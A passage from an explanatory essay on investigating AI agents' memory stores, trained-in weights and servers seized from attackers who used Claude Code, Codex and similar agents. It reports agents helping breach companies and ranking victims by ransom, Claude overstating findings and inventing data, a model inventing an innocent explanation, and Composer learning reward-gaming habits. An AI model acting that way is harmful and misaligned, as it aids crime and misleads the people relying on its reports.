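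Threader's developers ran the comparison, so it may somewhat overstate Threader's lead. The pattern within each column is more interesting, because Mem0 did nearly twice as well on what the user had said as on what the assistant had said. In the courier's case, the agent sets the task, so a store with this weakness might keep the courier's preferences but omit the instruction to collect an envelope from a locker, which is one of the main things an investigator would want from an agent file.

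Extraction can lose less information than this. EverMemOS also has a model rewrite conversations, but it makes about 13 times as many model calls as Mem0 for the same text, and it scored 84.8%. Keeping the raw text isn't enough by itself, since Self-RAG, which retrieves from text that no model has rewritten, scored lower, at 76.6%.

These scores measure retrieval as well as storage. Threader answered 82.6% of questions correctly when it retrieved 5 segments for each question, and 90.6% when it retrieved 12 from the same store. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the fact is missing from the store. An examiner who reads the whole database avoids retrieval errors, but not the errors a model made when it wrote the entries.

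Cai and colleagues also tested Mem0 on longer conversations, which they made by joining several LongMemEval sessions. As they joined more sessions, Mem0 produced fewer entries containing less text, its answers got worse, and more of the facts needed for the answers were missing or incomplete. An agent that handles several couriers in one long session would create similar conditions.

*HaluMem* (2025) separately tests whether a system extracts the right facts, updates them correctly when they change, and answers questions correctly. An examiner can therefore distinguish between facts the system omitted, facts it invented, and old facts it failed to replace or replaced wrongly. The systems tested had persistent trouble with coverage, accuracy and updating. Omission is probably the least dangerous of these errors for an examiner, who will search further when a name is missing but may stop after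 finding a wrong one.

### How a faulty summary could identify the wrong person

Suppose the courier writes on Thursday at six, "Dropped it at the office, Jonas Weber signed for it. Thanks for the 120." Weber is a receptionist who has never heard of the agent.

The memory system prompts a model to extract facts worth keeping from this message. The courier's handle doesn't look like a name, and the only personal name in the batch is Weber's, so the model writes that Jonas Weber delivered the envelope and received 120 euros. The system then compares this with the existing entry, "kestrel_88 wants payment sent to Marta Lind", classifies both as facts about the courier's identity, and keeps only the newer one. The store now contains a single statement that kestrel_88 is Jonas Weber, who delivered the envelope for 120 euros.

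The following week the agent has another job. It retrieves the entry and addresses the courier as Jonas. The courier has no reason to correct a stranger and just agrees to a time. The system extracts a new fact from this conversation, that Jonas Weber is free on Monday. An examiner would find two entries from different dates that agree, but the second depends entirely on the first. Du warns of this kind of spread, in which one bad write affects the store for many steps afterwards.

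If the transcripts have expired, the store wrongly links the courier's handle and payment to a man who signed for a delivery. A researcher using the HV A's index could have made much the same mistake by taking Martin Bangemann for the source, because his name card carries the number of the "Anna" case. Correcting either error requires another record. In the courier's case, the payment company's records would show that the money went to Marta Lind. An earlier version of the entry, in a backup or in the database's unused space, would show when the name changed.

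The same error can arise within a single session when the scaffold compacts the context window, and a name mentioned only once is among the details most likely to be lost. After compaction, the session transcript often still contains the original messages, so an examiner can compare them with the summary to find any differences. A memory store may not allow this comparison.

### When the agent's summary is better evidence

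The summary can be better evidence of what information an agent was acting on than the conversation is. If the agent retrieved the entry about Jonas Weber before it wrote to "Jonas", the entry explains a message that would look inexplicable from the original conversation. The examiner would still want proof that the entry was in the prompt, because an agent may store something and never retrieve it.

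A summary may also preserve context that the original message leaves out. If a courier writes "same place as last time", an agent with the earlier exchange in its context window might save "pickup at the station locker". If the earlier exchange is later lost, the agent's note is more informative than the courier's message, provided the agent understood the courier correctly.

Cai and colleagues also ran a second test, PersonaMem, which has much longer sessions. Threader had the best overall score, 70.0% against 65.2% for EverMemOS, but EverMemOS did better on questions about why a user had changed their mind, with 86.9% against 79.8%. A store that has already combined information from many conversations seems to help with some questions about patterns across them. An entry recording that kestrel_88 only works evenings might likewise summarise a dozen refusals that an examiner would take hours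 to collect.

The raw record is normally better than a summary for anything that happened once. In Du's example of useful consolidation, an agent turns a user's corrections on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February into a note that the user prefers day-month-year dates. The note is accurate but omits the dates of the corrections. An investigator needs to know who wrote a message, its exact words, how much money moved and when, and a summary can be wrong about any of these without looking wrong. A note that the agent paid the courier is also only a report of the payment, so it is weaker evidence than the tool call or the payment company's record.

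## Model weights: when past interactions are trained in

A memory store's entry about Marta Lind is text that someone can open and correct, but a model's weights have no such entries. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, because the server reads them to produce each token but doesn't write to them. Changing them takes a separate training program, which compares the model's predictions with some desired output, works out how each weight contributed to the error and saves new values. Unless someone runs that program, an open-weight model has the same weights after a year of conversations as it had before the first.

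An examiner can test whether the operator's conversations were trained into the model by comparing the checksum of the seized weights file with that of the published file. If they match, the conversations left nothing in the weights. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because converting a model to a lower numerical precision also changes the file.

The weights of commercial models also stay fixed during normal use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which people use a frozen model for months while the developers collect feedback, then train and release a new version. A conversation can influence that later version, but not the model that took part in it.

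### Four routes into the weights

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on saved conversations. The trainer supplies prompts with the desired replies, and the program adjusts the weights to make those replies more likely. Trainers often count only errors in predicting the reply. In the courier's case, the Wednesday message would be part of the prompt, and the agent's request to pay Marta Lind would be the reply. But the prompt already contains her name, so the model can get the reply right by copying it. Fine-tuning on raw transcripts may therefore improve the agent's ability to copy payees from messages more than its memory of this payee.

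Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs uses scores instead of example answers. The agent attempts a task several times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Information that never appears in the agent's own output is unlikely to enter the weights this way.

Either kind of training can change the whole model or only an adapter, and an adapter is small enough to train for one user. The common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

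$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank, $a$ is a fixed scale, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 adds 131,072 numbers to the original 16.8 million. The adapter is normally a separate file, so an examiner can distinguish it from the public model and run the model with and without it.

Some research designs update weights during use. Zhoubian and colleagues list Titans, TTT-E2E, Nested Learning and In-Place TTT, which adjust some of their parameters while reading to reduce an error. They warn of drift, instability and an objective that doesn't match what the designers wanted. The weights of such a model could differ before and after a year of conversations if the software saves the updates rather than discarding them at the end of a session.

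### Deployed systems in 2026

Cursor, which makes a programming editor, retrains a deployed model on data from its use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its coding model, Composer, and turns the users' responses into scores. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

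At that pace there could be 33 versions in a week. Rerunning an old session would require both the transcript and the version that was live at the time.

There is less evidence about other products. In February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.2, and the vendor Basenor, in its blog post *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, took this to mean continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. That is a guess, since weekly improvements could also come from new instructions or better software around the model. Some large providers use consumer chats, when users allow it, in the same slow cycle of training later models.

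Per-user adapters seem to be mostly a research subject. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Amazon and George Washington University, describes the memory of production agents as almost exclusively text. Gradient Flow, in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, expects saved memories and revised instructions to spread well before routine weight updates do. For most agents seized today, investigators can reasonably start by assuming that nobody has trained the weights on the agent's past interactions.

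### How much an adapter could hold

Researchers measure storage in weights with random text, because a model can predict ordinary English without having seen the particular sentence. A token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 carries 704. A model that has never seen the sequence needs about 704 bits to encode it, however good its English is. If a trained model's predictions allow an encoding of $\ell(x)$ bits, where $Q(x)$ is the probability with which the sequence $x$ was drawn, the model has memorised

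$$m(x) = \max(0,\; -\log_2 Q(x) - \ell(x))$$

bits of it. The researchers add this up over larger and larger training sets until the total stops growing, and that plateau is the capacity.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that GPT-style models trained from scratch can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different family of models, and found roughly 0.8 bits per parameter.

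An adapter might hold less per parameter than a fully trained model, since it can act only through a network that training doesn't change. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that LoRA adapters on a model of 2.2 million parameters held between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 when the full model was trained. On two Qwen2.5 models, the larger with 1.5 billion parameters, adapters held 2.0 to 2.5. An adapter attached only to the attention layers, which mix information between positions in the text, held less, at 0.53 bits per parameter on the smaller Qwen model.

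Suppose an operator trains a 40-million-parameter adapter on 1,000 agent files of 2,000 characters each. The files take up 2 megabytes as plain text.

| Assumed bits per parameter | Basis | Capacity of 40 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Whole models, Morris and colleagues | 18 megabytes |
| 2.0 | Adapters on Qwen2.5, Tan and colleagues | 10 megabytes |
| 0.8 | Random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 4 megabytes |
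| 0.53 | Attention-only adapter, Tan and colleagues | 2.7 megabytes |

The files fit in every row, in most with room to spare, because real text is repetitive and carries much less information than its size on disk suggests. The 3.6 figure may not apply to adapters, and these experiments did not test adapters on models above 1.5 billion parameters. Even so, capacity would be the obstacle only if an adapter performed far worse than the ones measured.

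Researchers disagree about which adapter ranks are most efficient. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that low ranks can store more knowledge per parameter, while Tan and colleagues found that rank 16 stored more per parameter than rank 1. The results may differ because the first paper measured usable knowledge and Tan and colleagues measured random tokens.

### Repetition

These capacities come from training that repeats each sequence many times. The Qwen runs behind the 2.2-bit measurement went through each sequence about 320 times, and training the largest adapter on the small model took about 32,000 passes. An operator fine-tuning an agent would probably make only a few.

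Tan and colleagues tested what a model retains after three training passes. They hid invented secrets, such as an eight-digit identifier (26.4 bits) for a made-up user, among 2,000 ordinary training prompts and fine-tuned an adapter on the mixture.

| Times the identifier appeared in the training set | Bits stored | Roughly how many candidates that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 180 |
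| 16 | 23.8 | 6 |

A phone number that an agent saw in one conversation probably couldn't be recovered from the model's weights, but one it used every week might be nearly recoverable. Agents' records can repeat a detail unintentionally, because each request resends the conversation so far. A training set made from saved requests might therefore include the courier's Wednesday message dozens of times.

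With reinforcement learning, the same adapter stored none of the secrets. The program never produced an eight-digit identifier, so there was no correct attempt to reward. Even a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set turned up in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts, too few for the adapter to store it. After training with either method, the program answered every test question correctly when the answer was in the prompt. An agent trained with reinforcement learning on thousands of deliveries could therefore become very good at arranging them without retaining any courier's number.

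Reinforcement learning can still store information specific to its training examples. On three-digit addition, where the model already produced most answers by itself, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, compared with about 193 for fine-tuning. Both totals are tiny, since even the fine-tuned adapter kept only about a tenth of a bit per example in a file that could have held millions of bits.

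### Stored facts that a question doesn't reach

A model can store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could complete its sentences but answered almost none of the questions, regardless of model size or length of training. Accuracy rose sharply when the training data included several wordings of each biography or versions with the sentences shuffled.

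They traced the failure to where the model attached the information. When the model trained on several wordings of each biography, the birth date was available as soon as the model read the person's name. When it trained on only one wording, the birth date depended on the rest of the biography, which a bare question doesn't include.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether models that learn a fact in one form can supply it when asked in another. One model first practised with facts in five forms, such as statements, questions and commands, while another practised with statements only. Both then received identical training on 1,000 new facts about invented countries, all in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both supplied the capital almost every time when given the opening of that sentence. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a form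 neither had seen, the model with varied practice supplied the capital for 97.7% of the facts. The model with statements only supplied it for none, even after four times as much training on the facts.

The last few words before the answer accounted for most of the difference in success rate. In a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, ending the failed request with "is" instead of a colon raised the success rate for capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. An examiner with a fine-tuned model should therefore try openings that resemble the training text. "Please send the transfer to" might bring out a name that "Who is kestrel_88?" does not. Failing to get an answer is poor evidence that the adapter doesn't contain the information.

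The order of training matters. Allen-Zhu and Li's models practised answering questions after learning the facts, while Jang and colleagues' successful model practised before learning them. An ordinary chat model has already seen many forms of question before anyone fine-tunes it on an agent's transcripts, so it will probably do better than the models that scored zero. However, the problem persists in models much larger than those Jang and colleagues used, which had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

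In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't reliably answer differently worded questions about 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had failed to recall when asked directly. Rare facts and reversed questions were the hardest, and a courier's name would be a very rare fact. Models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

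### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

The newest direct comparison for facts about a person is by Fang and colleagues, who used simulated histories of eight users, each with more than 100 sessions, from the HaluMem test. After every session, a model extracted the main facts and wrote questions and answers about them, which the program used to train an adapter for that user. The adapted model then had to answer from its weights alone, without notes or transcripts.

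They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method called on-policy self-distillation. The model with the adapter, called the student, answers a question without any notes. The original model, called the teacher, reads the user's recent notes and computes what it would have predicted at each point in the student's answer. Training reduces the gap between the two sets of predictions, added up over the whole answer:

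$$\text{gap} = \sum_{i} D(T_i \,\|\, S_i)$$

Here $T_i$ and $S_i$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the $i$-th token of the answer, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The table gives the percentage of 1,438 questions answered correctly.

| Question | Retrieval from text | Fine-tuned adapter | Self-distilled adapter | Adapter checked against text |
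|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 33.8 | 9.0 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Questions that conflict with the record | 58.6 | 53.3 | 76.0 | 66.1 |
| Facts that changed | 26.6 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
| Several facts combined | 10.1 | 7.6 | 24.1 | 36.7 |
| Applying what is known | 22.5 | 10.0 | 44.1 | 53.4 |
| Facts never recorded | 89.1 | 88.8 | 81.7 | 99.4 |
| All | 47.8 | 36.9 | 59.9 | 66.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did badly, even though the operator had turned every fact into questions and answers. Training on the raw dialogue did worse. Similarly, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, continued training on plain text worked poorly for sparse or recent facts. The self-distilled adapter outperformed retrieval for all eight users, so weights can serve as a memory for facts if the training is designed for that purpose.

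The adapter's advantage over retrieval was largely for recent facts. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapter's accuracy had fallen from 59.9% to 32.4%, while retrieval's had fallen only from 47.8% to 40.1%. Retrieval became the more accurate of the two after about 20 sessions. Later training overwrote the older facts, since an adapter stored unused on a disk doesn't change. An investigator interested in a delivery from March would therefore do better with a copy of the adapter from March than with the latest one.

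The adapters also made up answers about information they had never been given, including exact salaries and body weights, and gave different answers when asked again later. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, found a more severe form of this problem after training an adapter for each of 50 simulated users and asking about facts absent from their histories. The adapters correctly reported the absence 8.7% of the time, compared with 99.0% for retrieval. Explicitly instructing the adapters to say when something hadn't come up raised their rate to 53.3%. If an investigator asked such a model whether a second courier was involved, a confident yes would be very weak evidence that one was.

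### Episodes and habits

Training on past interactions tends to leave a model with habits, which are tendencies that show up across many situations, such as choosing station lockers for handovers. Investigators want episodes, which are particular events with dates, people and details, such as the transfer of 120 euros to Marta Lind on a Wednesday.

In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the adapters learned to decline questions about things outside the record from training examples written for that purpose. They kept this tendency over 100 further sessions, with accuracy on those questions rising from 81.7% to 88.1%, while accuracy on every kind of question about content collapsed. Deng found that per-user adapters predicted a writer's style much better than retrieval did for all 50 writers tested, but this advantage nearly disappeared with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

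Composer, a deployed product from Cursor, is an example. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so these calls were never penalized, and Composer began making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both habits. The habits came from a very large number of sessions, and nobody could trace them to one user.

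An agent trained on hundreds of deliveries might likewise offer 120 euros, suggest a locker and propose six o'clock without being told to. Such habits would be like an intelligence officer's way of working, and would not replace the officer's files. If two agents shared these habits, that could be only weak evidence that they had the same training, since the public text used to train every model also mentions lockers often.

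### Proving where an answer came from

Extraction tests prompt a model with the start of a suspected training text and check whether it continues correctly. Some add a small cue; *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the answer. Membership tests check whether the model predicts a text unusually well. Morris and colleagues argue that output alone doesn't prove memorisation, because people can steer a model into producing almost any string, and a model can also reach an answer by generalising. A seized model that completes a sentence with "Marta Lind" therefore hasn't necessarily memorised the name. They predict that membership tests won't work reliably for the average text in most modern models, because the training sets are too large, though a small adapter trained on a few files should be an easier target. The most convincing test would use a hard-to-guess detail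 known from another source, such as an account number from the payment company. If the model assigns that number a much higher probability than similar numbers with the adapter, but not without it, the adapter's training data very probably included the number.

Even that wouldn't show who wrote the number down, when, or in which conversation. The training file would show this, or at least come closer, and every fine-tuning run needs one. An investigator who finds an adapter should look for that file before questioning the model. The file needs careful reading because some training files contain deliberate falsehoods. Fang and colleagues' method generates questions that state a fact wrongly, so that the model learns to correct them. A file made this way for the courier could include a question that wrongly treats Jonas Weber as the payee, and a search for his name would return that question.

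### Will more memory move into weights?

Cost is one reason to expect past interactions to be trained into model weights. A text memory adds tokens to every request, while an adapter adds none. Fang and colleagues estimate that training an adapter becomes cheaper than putting the whole history in the prompt after about 600 questions. It becomes cheaper than retrieval only after on the order of 100,000 questions, which few individual histories would ever reach. The savings are therefore greatest for knowledge that thousands of users share, like a common workflow. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training a model on sessions from a narrower group makes it more likely that some detail about one person repeats often enough for the model to retain it.

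The argument for storing memory as text is that people can inspect and correct it. Du asks where in the weights a user's birthday would be, and notes that methods for deleting it are immature. Cai and colleagues kept Threader's memory as text partly because weight updates are hard to revise and can damage what the model already knew. Even researchers who favor storing memory in weights have trouble with corrections. When Fang and colleagues replayed old answers during training to slow forgetting, the adapter did worse on facts that had changed, because the replay retaught it the outdated versions. If the courier had switched handles, that adapter might have given the old one, kestrel_88.

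Their best results came from combining the adapter with a text store. The adapter answered first, a checker compared its answer with the stored text, and the original model rewrote the 62% of answers that the text didn't support. This system needs the full text store to work, so an investigator would still find the couriers' details there. It also took nearly twice as much computing time to answer the questions as either the adapter or retrieval alone, so an operator would adopt it for its accuracy.

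## Recovered servers: AI agents used by human attackers

Investigators who recovered attackers' AI agents in 2026 worked mostly from text files, not model weights. In the cases below, people directed the agents, usually to break into computers, and left the records on servers where others found them. The records concern operators and victims, and nobody in them corresponds to the courier, because the agents weren't recruiting anyone.

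### The working directory that OALABS received

In June 2026 a friend contacted OALABS, a group of security researchers, about an intruder who was using the friend's server to attack other companies. The friend had downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the intruder had put full copies of Claude Code and Codex on the server and controlled them remotely, so the directory contained transcripts of more than 1,000 sessions.

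The transcripts included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' visible reasoning and any blocks for breaking the providers' rules. There were only ten blocks, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The collection was so large that the researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help analyse it. Claude's safeguards blocked parts of that work several times.

The directory also contained tools and logs that documented breaches of at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that for each successful target, Claude drafted an account of how the attacker got in and estimated what the stolen data might be worth. In one session, it ranked the companies by likely ransom in a report titled "Goldmine". The logs did not confirm that the attacker had sold any data or stolen any money.

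He also used Claude for personal tasks. He asked it to help edit his résumé, which gave his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home IP address to the agent. The researchers concluded from these details and other evidence that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

Either detail alone would be weak evidence, because people edit résumés for friends and an IP address normally leads to an internet subscription, which a household may share. But the two details came up in separate conversations, and an investigator could check the address with the internet provider.

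The friend saved only this directory, not a disk image, and cleaning the server probably destroyed some of the system logs that could have confirmed the transcripts.

### The previous owner's history

The attacker had copied Claude Code onto the server from another machine instead of installing it. The file dates went back months before the break-in, and some of the sessions were about website design and other harmless projects. Claude Code's default 30-day clean-up had evidently not deleted these sessions.

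When OALABS put the sessions in order, they found that the installation had belonged to a software developer who ran Claude on a rented server at Hetzner, a hosting company. The attacker compromised that server on 2 February 2026. On 16 February he copied all of it to a machine he controlled at another hosting company, Vultr. The researchers could date these events because he had used Claude in the break-in, and its session logs recorded the activity. Judging by the logs, he and the developer were using the same Claude installation.

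This creates a serious risk of blaming the wrong person, because a transcript labels all prompts as the user's, whoever typed them. The developer could easily have asked for help with a résumé too, so the name in a résumé helps only once an investigator knows which of the two supplied it. Sessions that began on the copied machine after 16 February are presumably the attacker's. To attribute sessions from the two weeks before that, an investigator would need other evidence, such as login records, the subject of the session or the language of the prompts.

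Suppose the developer had used the agent in January to hire kestrel_88 for a legitimate delivery. The stolen copy would contain the courier's handle, Marta Lind's name and the payment, in the same folder as the records of 14 breaches. Someone who treated the folder as one person's history would conclude that the courier worked for a criminal. The attacker's agent might also load the developer's old notes from the memory store and send the courier a message about Thursday. The HV A's registration numbers created a similar problem, because a single number could lead to 29 name cards.

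The provider's records could also point to the wrong person. If the copied installation was still signed in to the developer's account, Anthropic would have received the attacker's requests under the developer's name. Some attackers appear to use AI accounts and access tokens stolen from companies instead of paying for their own, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The attacker in the OALABS case had other stolen Claude installations in compressed archives, and each installation may contain another uninvolved person's history.

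An innocent owner's agent can confuse an investigation even when nobody has copied anything. *Codex Red*, by the security company Huntress, describes a developer who used Codex to deal with malicious activity on a Linux machine. Codex quieted the fan noise from a hidden cryptocurrency miner but did not fully remove the threat, and the commands it ran for the victim made it harder for Huntress to work out what had happened.

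### Three exposed servers

Three other investigations began with material that attackers had left accessible on the internet. Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Claims Journal (2026) reports on the breach of Mexican government agencies that the Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* describes a server, found in April 2026, that an operator used to collect stolen credentials on a large scale.

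| Case | Evidence from the five places | Other evidence | What was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | Possibly a memory store, in the form of AI-written plans | Victims' configurations, source code, notes in Russian | The operator's name; any mention of session transcripts |
| Mexican government | Logs: long conversations with Claude | Scripts, reports on stolen data | The attacker's identity; confirmation from several of the agencies |
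| Bissa | Logs: Claude Code transcripts and OpenClaw logs | Scripts, stolen data, a Telegram account | The operator's legal name; how the operator reached some of the victims |

None of the three accounts describes evidence from weights, which stayed with the commercial providers, or from embeddings or a server's working memory.

#### FortiGate

AWS found the server during routine monitoring. The operator had stored plans, credentials and victims' data there without encryption. The AI-written plans would count as a memory store only if a model read them again in later sessions, and AWS doesn't report that one did. AWS describes a person using at least two AI services for planning and programming, possibly through ordinary chat as much as through agents.

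Without transcripts, investigators have to infer what AI contributed. AWS relied partly on the style of the code, such as comments that only repeat a function's name, which is weaker evidence than a saved request and reply. AWS also describes one request, in which the operator gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network and asked for a plan, but doesn't explain how it saw the request. AWS attributes the campaign to one person or a small group, probably with financial motives.

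#### The Mexican agencies

Gambit's researchers found the conversations while trying out new ways to observe hackers online. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) says the materials came from servers the attacker controlled. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, more than 1,000 prompts led to more than 5,000 commands over about two and a half months, and the campaign reached nine agencies.

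The attack also produced files that worked much like a memory store shared by two models. A 17,550-line program sent stolen data to OpenAI's model, which wrote 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers. The attacker then gave the reports to Claude.

In the recovered conversations, the attacker kept asking Claude where else government identities might be stored, which suggested to Gambit that some of the targets were opportunistic. The conversations also include the attacker's instruction to delete logs and command history, and Claude's objection to it.

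Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. The conversations are good evidence of what the attacker asked for, but the agencies' server logs would be better evidence of what left their networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, which is evidence that the conversations are genuine. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused the attacker's prohibited requests. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant different requests.

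The accounts also disagree about how many people were involved. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Transcripts alone may not be enough to determine the number, because several people sharing an account would all appear as the user.

#### Bissa

The Bissa server held more than 13,000 files. Claude Code's transcripts show the operator using the agent to understand, repair and document a program that looked for vulnerable websites and collected passwords and access keys from them. The transcripts include some of the model's reasoning. The program's records list more than 900 successful break-ins.

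The agents' records did not identify the operator, though OpenClaw's logs contained a bot's Telegram handle. The link to a person came from ordinary scripts outside the agents' folders, which contained another bot's access token and the number of the chat where it sent alerts. The researchers looked these up through Telegram and found a private chat with two members, that bot and someone with the display name "Dr. Tube".

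The operator had also uploaded stolen files to a third-party online storage service, where The DFIR Report counted over 400 archives from 10 to 21 April 2026. Two older storage areas, from September and November 2025, no longer held anything recoverable. The report covers three victims. The researchers had direct evidence of the break-in for one of them. For the other two, they had the stolen data but could not tell how the operator had first got in.

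In a similar case, the security company CloudSEK found an operator's whole home folder open to the internet, with transcripts from several coding agents. The operator had assigned the agents work through Telegram, and the transcripts preserved the prompts that a person had typed.

### Cisco Talos's collection

In August 2026 the networking company Cisco's threat-research group, Cisco Talos, published findings from a larger set of records. Its researchers collected files that hackers had accidentally exposed online, including prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. They call the result "a significant corpus" but give no total. They do give the number of sessions for three of their cases:

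- five sessions from a bulk-email operation
- 64 from a Portuguese-speaking security tester
- two from a Chinese-speaking operator who was trying to get into paid AI and video services

The number of sessions is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. The Chinese-speaking operator's two sessions contained more than 4,200 tool actions, while the tester's 64 sessions contained just over 500 shell commands. So the 1,000 sessions in the OALABS case could represent a lot of activity or fairly little.

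In another case, Cisco Talos had an operator's instruction and settings files for an AI assistant, but no transcript. The operator had also left tools, logs and stolen data from what appeared to be 54 targets. The instruction file recorded that the operator spoke French through voice input, and the settings let the assistant run 121 types of command without asking. An examiner can learn the operator's language, aims and working methods from such files, but not what the operator asked for on a particular day.

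Memory entries were useful in two other cases. A Russian-speaking fraudster had saved a note in which they claimed to be a security tester whose targets were all approved in advance, and the file paths in the note contained a username. A Spanish-speaking operator had built an OpenClaw agent with the persona "Alex", and the agent kept a diary of its operations. A single entry can help explain an agent's behaviour in many transcripts.

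Some people in the collection were probably doing nothing wrong. One workspace belonged to a researcher in a real bug-bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws, and its files listed the systems the researcher had permission to test. The Portuguese-speaking tester is harder to judge, having a report attributed to a security company but also trying passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. Only the client can confirm a claim of permission recorded in a transcript.

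### False statements in agents' records

An earlier case shows that agents' own reports can be unreliable. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with a handful of confirmed intrusions. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, though Anthropic gives no error rate. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and described publicly available information as a critical discovery.

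Claude also wrote structured notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, so that one operator could take over from another. Anyone who seized those notes would have a list of stolen credentials but could not tell from the notes which ones had never worked. The attackers could not tell either, so they had to check Claude's claims themselves.

Tool results can be wrong too, and a transcript would accurately record a wrong result. In the bulk-email case, AI had built the system that counted deliveries, and its counts were repeatedly implausible. One report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, which the operator himself questioned. Only the email providers' records could corroborate the deliveries. The logs also contain emails that the AI drafted for a political-themed game promotion, but they don't show whether anyone sent them.

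A model may also invent an innocent explanation. The same operator claimed the addresses came from his own former users. The AI accepted this and suggested that the names of other companies in the data were just labels chosen by an internal team. The operator had not said so, and had elsewhere described the data sets as separate outside audiences. An investigator who read only the AI's explanation could mistake it for evidence about where the addresses came from.

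Another of Cisco Talos's cases had stronger evidence of the crime but only weak evidence of the agent's part in it. An operator ran cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines, and the mining service's logs recorded payments to the operator's wallet. The recovered conversations did not directly connect AI with the mining tools.

Records of failure are probably more reliable than records of success, since most of the known errors overstate success, though a model can misread a failure too. The FortiGate operator's notes list patched systems and closed ports, and the final assessment of one victim described its main systems as "well-protected".

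### Who is missing from the sample

Each of these recoveries was possible because the operator made a mistake. AWS rates the FortiGate operator's security as inadequate, and a Cisco Talos researcher told Axios that the collection came from similar lapses. Nobody knows how many people run such agents or what share expose their files, so the cases can't show how common any kind of operator is. Talos also chose its examples to cover a range of activity rather than to be representative.

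Careless operators can still be skilled, and Talos found some who had built sophisticated tools. Claude Code saves the same kinds of entries for careful and careless users, so these cases are reasonable evidence of what a transcript contains if an investigator obtains it. The bias does make them poor evidence of how often investigators will obtain one, or how often it will include something as helpful as a résumé.

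Providers see a different set of attackers. Anthropic detected the espionage group from its own records rather than a seized server, and mapped the operation over ten days. But it could see only the group's use of Claude. Providers can't see models that run on other people's machines. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running an open-weight model on cloud systems it had broken into. None of the recovered servers described above belonged to such a group.

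Security companies also have a reason to publish dramatic cases and leave dull ones unpublished. Gambit released its first account of the Mexican breach on the day it announced $61 million in funding, though the timing doesn't make the account false.

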